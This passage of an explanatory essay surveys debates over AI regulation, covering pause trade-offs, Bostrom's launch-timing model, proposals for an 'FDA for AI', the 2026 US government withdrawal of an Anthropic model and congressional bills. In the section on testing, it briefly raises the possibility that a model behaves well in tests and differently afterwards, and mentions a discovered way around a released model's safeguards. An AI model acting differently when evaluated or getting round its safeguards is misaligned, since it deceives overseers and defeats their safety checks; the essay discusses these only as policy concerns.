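Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, was frustrated by Tabarrok's essay. He said that the people calling for regulation knew that it stifles progress and that companies capture regulators, but wanted it anyway because they thought a world without it was "even more doomed". This explains why someone might risk having a bad regulator, but not why an AI agency would avoid the FDA's faults.

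Kokotajlo had a better answer, which was to choose rules that leave less room for those faults, rather than to support more AI regulation in general. At a minimum, he wanted companies to tell the public what their internal systems could do, so that nobody could build AGI in secret. They would also have to publish each system's intended goals and limits, and their reasons for believing the system would keep to them, so anyone could see if those reasons were weak.

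This is close to what Tabarrok wanted from the FDA. Both men would have the state make companies disclose information and leave the decision to somebody else. Officials with no power of approval can't wrongly delay anything, but they also can't stop a company that publishes an alarming document and then carries on. Kokotajlo's most ambitious proposal would close that gap by moving all AGI research into one United Nations project, whose members would vote on every major training run. He would also have welcomed a pause, because he thought a simple halt was harder for companies to corrupt than a complicated rule, but he believed they were too powerful to let it happen.

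A commenter called cousin_it challenged the premise about short horizons, asking why we should trust companies that look no further than the next quarter's profit if governments can't handle extinction because they look no further than the next election. Tabarrok replied that the price of an asset reflects its future earnings. A farmer about to retire could exhaust the soil in the last season, but the farm would then sell for less, whereas a politician about to leave office has nothing similar to sell. The commenter objected that this reasoning would also make democracy pointless, since politicians who cared only about themselves would all obey the highest bidder.

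The farm example shows that a market can make owners think ahead when they bear the loss themselves, but an AI company's shareholders bear only a tiny part of the loss from extinction. If a company could raise its value by 5% by taking a 1% risk of killing everyone, its expected value would still rise by about 4%, so a purely profit-seeking owner would accept. Tabarrok conceded that companies' incentives are badly wrong in important ways, and said the question was whether governments could be relied on to improve them.

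### Regulation as a cause of catastrophe

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought that strong regulation might bring about the disaster it was meant to prevent. A government with enough power to stop AI everywhere might become totalitarian and never fall, or it might take over development itself and do a worse job of alignment than the companies would have. He was unsure how likely this was, but thought it likely enough that people who put the risk from AI at 10% might no longer be natural allies of people who put it above 80%.

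Ngo also rejected the argument that a desperate situation justifies desperate measures. He repeated a reply from another researcher, Scott Garrabrant, that people who think everything is doomed should try not to mess anything up. If they are right, humanity will probably lose whatever they do, so its best hope is that they are wrong. In that case, a drastic intervention could ruin a world that would have survived.

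His objection weakens the defence of selective precaution that people had used since 2022, which assumed that wrongful delay could do only limited harm. This is true of the FDA, because a patient who misses a drug does not endanger everyone else. But if an AI regulator's mistakes could also lead to permanent tyranny or extinction, then delaying AI and not delaying it both risk enormous harm, and the only way to choose between them is to compare how likely each harm is.

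Ngo complained that advocates had written very little about this. One attempt to address it is *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a set of very short stories about rules that backfire. Its author strongly expected more than one of these patterns to appear if heavy regulation passed.

Kokotajlo replied that he had raised regulatory capture with Ngo many times over two years and had called it the most likely outcome. He compared regulation to surgery, which often goes badly but may still be right for a patient who will otherwise die. He challenged Ngo to name a rule that the most worried people were seriously promoting and that had a significant chance of causing catastrophe. Reporting requirements clearly do not carry that level of risk, but his United Nations project is harder to defend because whoever gained control of it would have no competitor. Another participant,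 Wei Dai, had arguably lived under totalitarianism and still supported a pause, partly because he thought AGI itself made totalitarianism more likely.

### The price of a one-year pause

Matthew Barnett, who had opposed a long pause in the 2023 debate, agreed with Ngo. He added that if AI would bring great medical advances, rules that delay it will cause the early deaths of people alive today, including "our family and friends". This is the "invisible graveyard" argument against FDA delay, applied to delay caused by people who worry about AI. Kokotajlo asked whether Barnett would then accept a pause of one year but not ten, and they worked out what trade-off he would accept.

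Before the pandemic, about 0.7% of people died each year. With 8 billion people alive, that is 56 million deaths. Removing one percentage point of extinction risk saves 80 million lives on average. So if AI would end ordinary deaths and only people now alive count, a one-year pause must cut the risk by more than 56/80, or 0.7 points. In general, a pause is worthwhile if

Δ × (1 + w) > 0.7 × s × T

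Here Δ is the cut in extinction risk in percentage points, T is the length of the pause in years, s is the share of deaths that AI would prevent, and w is the weight given to future generations, as a multiple of the weight given to everyone now alive.

| Length of pause | Share of deaths AI would prevent | Weight on future generations | Cut in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | All | None | 0.7 points |
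| 10 years | All | None | 7 points |
| 1 year | Half | None | 0.35 points |
| 1 year | All | Equal to everyone alive | 0.35 points |
| 10 years | All | 99 times everyone alive | 0.07 points |

The calculation counts lives but ignores how much longer each person would have lived. That is fair if AI would reverse ageing, because an 80-year-old who dies just before it arrives loses as many centuries as anyone else. If AI would only cure diseases, without extending lifespans much, the old people who make up most of a year's deaths lose far fewer years than the average victim of extinction. A smaller cut in extinction risk would then justify the delay.

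Kokotajlo's first guess was that a one-year pause around the time of AGI would improve the odds of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points, about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. Taken literally, this supports the longer pause, since the other nine years would add another ten points, more than the 6.3 lost to delay at 0.7 a year. Barnett put the total risk at not much more than 10%, so he doubted that any policy could cut it by ten points. He found it plausible that a one-year pause could cut it by more than 0.7 points, but was sceptical of the ways people said a pause would help. Kokotajlo asked which ways he meant, and Barnett did not answer in that discussion.

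The same reasoning counts against long delays for drugs, because the damage a drug can do is limited once doctors stop prescribing it. On Gieringer's figures, delaying the heart drug timolol by one year led to at least 6,500 deaths. A disaster like thalidomide caused up to 19,000 casualties, so the delay was worthwhile only if it cut the chance of such a disaster by about 34 percentage points. Even if timolol had only a 50% chance of working in 1974, the expected loss from the whole delay was half of Gieringer's 45,000 deaths, or 22,500, which is more than the casualties from the entire disaster. Timolol was unusually valuable, though, and a short delay for a minor drug could easily be worthwhile.

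An FDA critic can therefore support a pause in AI using the same method of calculation, but that method also limits how long the pause should last. Someone who counts only people alive today and puts the risk at 10% should refuse to wait more than about 14 years, even if waiting would remove the risk completely. At Alexander's estimate of 20%, the limit is about 28 years.

### Bostrom's surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, developed the most detailed version of this calculation. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumed that the average person has 40 years left to live, and would have 1,400 if AI reduced everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is between launching now and never, launching raises life expectancy whenever

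(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the risk that everyone dies. This holds for any risk below 97%. If AI would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit drops to 33%.

Bostrom then let safety research reduce the risk each year and looked for the best time to launch. These are some of the waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, before any discounting of the future:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
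|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The longest waits come when research progresses at a moderate pace, because slow research adds little safety during the wait and fast research is soon finished.

The shorter waits depend on a questionable number. To get 40 years of remaining life from a constant death rate, Bostrom set the rate at 1/40, or 2.5% a year. That would mean 200 million deaths in the first year. He himself gave the actual figure as 170,000 deaths a day, which comes to 62 million a year, or 0.78% of humanity. In his model the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

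p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after AI, and r is the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk. Take a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year. With m₀ at 2.5%, the launch comes after eight months, at a risk of nearly 19%. With m₀ at 0.78%, it comes after about eleven years, at a risk of about 6%. The real answer would be somewhat shorter, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it would still be years rather than months.

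Bostrom's later models assume that safety research speeds up once developers have an AGI to study. The best plan is then usually to reach AGI quickly and pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely, which fits Kokotajlo's guess about a well-timed year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) favours an early pause instead. In its scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the accumulated hazard during the wait but reduces it by 0.201 afterwards, because computing power keeps growing and the developer then passes through the dangerous stages faster. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the total risk because the model on hold is dangerous by then. An early pause could also raise the total risk if moving faster makes each step disproportionately riskier.

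Bostrom's waiting times do not account for governments behaving badly. He listed that danger separately, with examples much like Tabarrok's and Ngo's: military exemptions, rules that create paperwork without safety, and an enforcement system that turns totalitarian. For this reason, he said his results did not by themselves support any policy.

Bostrom's critics objected most to his counting only people now alive. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, complained that this left out future generations, whom many living people care about, and that Bostrom never asked whether humanity consented to the operation. Haggstrom wanted a solid majority of the world's population to agree. One reader pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he did not hold the view himself but thought it might be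 part of a more plausible one.

Whether to delay AI can depend on how much weight future people are given. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that for a planner who values all future welfare equally, no burst of growth can make up for extinction, because a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value. A planner who discounts the future may accept even certain extinction later in return for enough growth now. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* counts only short-term effects, arguing that experts can't predict what a housing policy will do over thirty years, let alone what an AI policy will do over billions. But one of Bostrom's readers observed that extinction is an exception, since it is easy to predict that a country with no people left will still have none later.

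Other readers asked why Bostrom had not given more attention to other ways of keeping people alive, such as research on ageing. He agreed that progress there would justify a longer wait. In one of his scenarios, with AGI already available and a 50% risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 if ordinary medicine first cuts death rates to the level he expects from AI. He doubted this would happen quickly, partly because new treatments must go through long clinical trials. Faster drug approval would therefore reduce the number of people who die during a pause in AI.

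## Government approval of AI models before release, from academic proposal to the US debate of 2026

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the FDA's methods would work on AI, a question that people on both sides of the debate over an FDA for AI had not considered in much detail. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has written a history of the agency, but the paper takes no position on whether the FDA is too slow.

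Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory tests combined with a veto based on the results. The veto can apply to any later step, not only to a sale. President Biden's 2023 order on AI made developers report certain test results, but it did not make release depend on them. Firms test more when a regulator can refuse approval, because the regulator usually wants more evidence than they do. Drug companies also need to stay on good terms with the agency because they earn most from their newest products, and it will judge the next one. Most of the cost of approval regulation comes from the tests rather than the decision itself.

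### Where an AI model differs from a drug

A drug's molecule stays the same after the FDA approves it, but other companies can change what an AI model can do by retraining it slightly or connecting it to new software. A regulator would have to decide which changes make a new product. It would also struggle to pool evidence, because a report about one version may not apply to the next, whereas thousands of patients on a drug have all taken the same molecule.

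Unlike a failed drug left on a shelf, an unreleased AI model could still cause harm if somebody stole it or built one like it, so Carpenter and Ezell ask whether approval should come earlier, before a large training run or even before a company operates a large data centre. The FDA also gets a lot of help from doctors who control prescriptions, insurers who pay only for listed drugs, and injured patients who can sue. Businesses that build on somebody else's AI model have no such institutions around them yet, and they often know less about the model than its developer.

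Measuring the danger is harder still. Drug reviewers mostly know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and researchers have spent decades working out how to detect them and how likely they are. With AI, people may not know how likely the possible harms are, or even what they are. One common test is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that regulators run on financial firms, which cover only the scenarios testers have already imagined. Before the 2008 crash, those tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave well in a test and differently afterwards, as Alexander had feared.

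The harm-minimising rule for drug trials works because a statistician can set the chance that a useless drug will pass. Nobody can yet design a test that a catastrophic AI model has a known chance of passing, which is awkward for anyone who defends selective precaution by calculation. Carpenter and Ezell do not treat the lack of such a test as a reason for maximum caution, and they warn that an imagined end of the world should not automatically trigger the strictest rule.

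Enforcement would be difficult too. Even the FDA has trouble making companies finish the follow-up studies they promise. For the new drugs it approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later. Banks face more than 60,000 government examiners, and AI has no comparable workforce. Officials could detect large training runs by the computing power they use, but developers could move to a country with looser rules, and their models might still cause harm elsewhere.

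Carpenter and Ezell concluded that the conditions for effective approval regulation might not exist yet but could develop. In 1906 Congress gave the government power only to remove bad drugs from sale. It added review before sale in the 1930s and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. An AI regulator could likewise start with registration, test reports and a system for reporting accidents, and learn from these what to measure. Strict US rules might also spread abroad, since European drug regulators gradually moved towards the tougher American standard. They admit, however, that the worst AI disasters might be hard to recover from, so learning by experience could come too late.

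### "Just like an FDA drug"

American officials took up the idea because of concerns about computer security. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, and when it wanted to add more, the White House refused.

On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the White House was studying an order that would allow risky models to be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Federal News Network, *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*, 2026). The order was meant to protect business and government networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). That aim fitted Tabarrok's prediction that governments would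 regulate misuse and neglect misalignment.

The fullest attack on Hassett's idea appeared in Out of Control, the newsletter of Neil Chilson, a lawyer who had co-written a critique of AI licensing in 2023. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* opens with the FDA's delay in approving beta blockers, which Gieringer had also criticised. The FDA approved the first of them, propranolol, three years after it became available in Europe, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. The article argues that delaying an AI model could do wider damage than delaying a drug, because the same model might read medical scans, speed up drug discovery and find security flaws.

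It also compared the 10 to 15 years that a typical drug takes to develop with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model often lasts. The comparison is a little unfair, because the years run from a drug's discovery to its registration, and the FDA's review of the finished application is a small part of them. But clinical trials take up much of the rest, and a model would be obsolete before it got through anything similar. The harm from delay therefore depends on what tests the regulator demands.

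Critics also complained that approval favours big firms, which can pay for lawyers and survive a delay, over start-ups, universities and open-source developers. Carpenter and Ezell had thought approval regulation might work best where a few large firms dominate, because officials can keep watch on them. A rule limited to the most advanced models would spare most small developers, but it could still protect the leaders from anyone about to catch up.

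The newsletter's last objection was that AI models produce speech, so making developers get permission before release looks like prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) count as speech, but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing system.

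Chilson was right to argue in his newsletter that a safety review should count the benefits lost to delay, as Barnett had demanded of a pause. But he mentioned the harm from a wrongful approval only as "some dangerous uses". Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance neglected the same harm in *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (Washington Examiner, 2026). His fear that cautious officials would refuse life-saving medical AI on a hunch that it might one day give bad information is plausible, but he did not discuss the hacking that had prompted the plan.

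Mowshowitz kept to his 2023 position. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, written in early May about the reported plans, he called formal approval for the leading companies' biggest models good and perhaps already necessary. He accepted most of the objections, agreeing that approval would slow the spread of benefits, favour insiders and give customers a reason to avoid American models. But AI had moved closer to the exception he made in 2023. He expected the White House to handle approval badly because it had made no preparations. He wanted clear rules and testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose voluntary tests had not noticeably slowed releases.

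### A voluntary order and a forced withdrawal

The White House soon backed away from Hassett's remark. Its chief of staff, Susie Wiles, promised that Trump would empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy". Görgen (2026) reports in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that Trump then cancelled the signing of a much milder order on 21 May, after calls with Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. The draft only invited companies to give the government access 90 days before launch and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, but Trump said it "could have been a blocker".

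Görgen thought the comparison with the FDA was wrong from the start, because the draft assigned testing to the National Security Agency, which would have done it in secret. The FDA is a civilian body that takes public comment on its rules and has to defend its decisions in court.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. It kept the ban on mandatory licensing, cut early access to at most 30 days, and told officials to build a classified benchmark for deciding which models were powerful enough to include. Two analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank, doubted in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that the order would change much, since the main developers already let CAISI test their models. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* gave the benchmark more weight, as the foundation that a mandatory system would need. The benchmark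 might supply part of what Carpenter and Ezell found missing, but it measures only skill at hacking.

Ten days later the government stopped a release by other means. Dean Ball, who had helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, described the events in *Leviathan Waking*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with strong safeguards, without waiting for the government's explicit approval. When officials learned of a way around some of the safeguards, they told the company to take the model down, but it did not. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export powers to bar all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone until 1 July. An essay for the Harvard Law Review found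 export law a strained basis for the ban, partly because Trump's own officials had cancelled a rule that would have covered model weights.

Ball retold the episode as a story about a country with no FDA. A drug company warns that its cancer cure is lethal if the dose is slightly too high. It releases the drug carefully but skips a new government review because it is voluntary. A few patients end up in hospital, and the government bans the drug indefinitely. The real FDA can't act like this, because it may refuse a drug only on grounds set out in law, must explain its refusal in writing, and faces appeals that can end in court.

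People who disagreed about approval regulation agreed that the government's action was worse than approval regulation. In *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, Chilson's newsletter compared it to the FDA suddenly ordering everyone to stop drinking milk. Transformer, a news outlet sympathetic to AI safety, called it the worst version of licensing in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, because it was arbitrary and came after the release. The Cato Institute (2026) warned that an FDA for AI would punish companies that were out of political favour, and Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Department of War.

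The withdrawal weakens the case for the 2022 forum proposal, which had welcomed arbitrary rules. The administration used arbitrary power to stop two models for nineteen days, and the company affected had long asked for stricter regulation and had publicised the dangers of its own product. Other companies now have less reason to be open about such dangers. The episode also counts against Alexander's claim that regulation fails in a predictable direction, since the same administration went from hardly any control to a worldwide ban in a few weeks.

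On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that officials had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In early August the administration reportedly finished its framework for the voluntary reviews but kept the text secret. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary "in name only". Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, announced that Protect Democracy was suing for information about it. In October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also called the system de facto licensing, and it was still unclear which models it covered. The government now had the veto in Carpenter and Ezell's definition but had published no standard for the tests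 that should guide it.

### Supervising the company instead of the model

Ball wanted Congress to replace this with a proper law, but he did not want an FDA for AI either. In September 2025 he had told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that regulators should treat AI companies more like banks, supervising how a company manages its risks rather than its individual products, because AI products change constantly. Ball would choose which companies to cover by their spending on research and development, since thresholds based on computing power go out of date. Companies already track this spending carefully because it is tax-deductible, and if anything they overstate it.

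This avoids having to decide when a model counts as new, since a company is much easier to identify. But officials would have less chance of catching a dangerous model before release, and bank supervision, with its 60,000 examiners, is hardly light. Ball would give much of the work to competing private bodies under public oversight. Politicians would decide how much risk to accept, and the private bodies would work out how to measure it. Unless the public overseer is strict, these bodies might compete to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before 2008.

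Ball himself applies precaution selectively. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, he opposes pauses and nearly all regulation of AI, and is sceptical of existential risk. He makes an exception for catastrophic misuse, such as cyberattacks on hospitals and power plants. He argues that lawsuits can't deter it, because a developer worth $800 billion would go bankrupt long before paying for $5 trillion of damage. He also fears that the security services will try to monopolise AI unless the law limits their role first. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports that he has since joined OpenAI, a company his proposal would cover, to build a policy team.

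Ball took his summary of the aim from Cowen, who had recently called for "sustainable methods of perpetual interference" that would improve safety somewhat and give governments some control, but not too much. Cowen is still as wary of the state as he was in 2023, but he now gives it a permanent role in AI safety. He may have changed his position more for political reasons than because he thinks AI is more dangerous, since he also wanted governments to have "the feeling of control".

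### The bills of December 2026

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Only the MONITOR Act would require approval before release.

| Proposal | Approval before release | Who tests the models | Safety rules |
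|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Required | Independent organisations | A full licensing system |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Not required, but the government can block a release | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding federal standards |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Not required, but the government can block a release | Independent organisations | No binding federal standards |

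Under MONITOR, a developer cannot release a model until the regulator agrees. A power to block releases instead puts the burden on the regulator, much as American drug law did before 1962. The difference matters if FDA critics are right that officials prefer the safety of doing nothing, because inaction holds a model back under MONITOR but lets it through under a system that relies on blocking.

The SAFE draft is nevertheless the strictest of the three. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Evaluators would test models before a company used them even internally, which partly answers the worry that a model could do harm before release. CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight, and Hashim thinks these powers would let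 it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. These provisions deal with misalignment as well as misuse, so Tabarrok's prediction fits this draft less well than it fitted Hassett's plan. The liability rule still has the weakness Ball identified, which is that a bankrupt company can't pay for a catastrophe.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. Hashim considers 18 months a very long wait at the current pace of AI. In the meantime, the White House's AI task force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

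Hashim called the bills "an immensely positive sign". On the rationalist forum LessWrong, *Congress moves at tech pace* had welcomed the first version of FRONTIER in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes that version as a system of audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. In June, Chilson's newsletter had published a call for a law with clear standards, transparent procedures and civilian control. FRONTIER is closer to such a law than MONITOR, which would create the approval system the newsletter had attacked in May. Only the SAFE draft has sponsors from both parties, with a single Republican among them.
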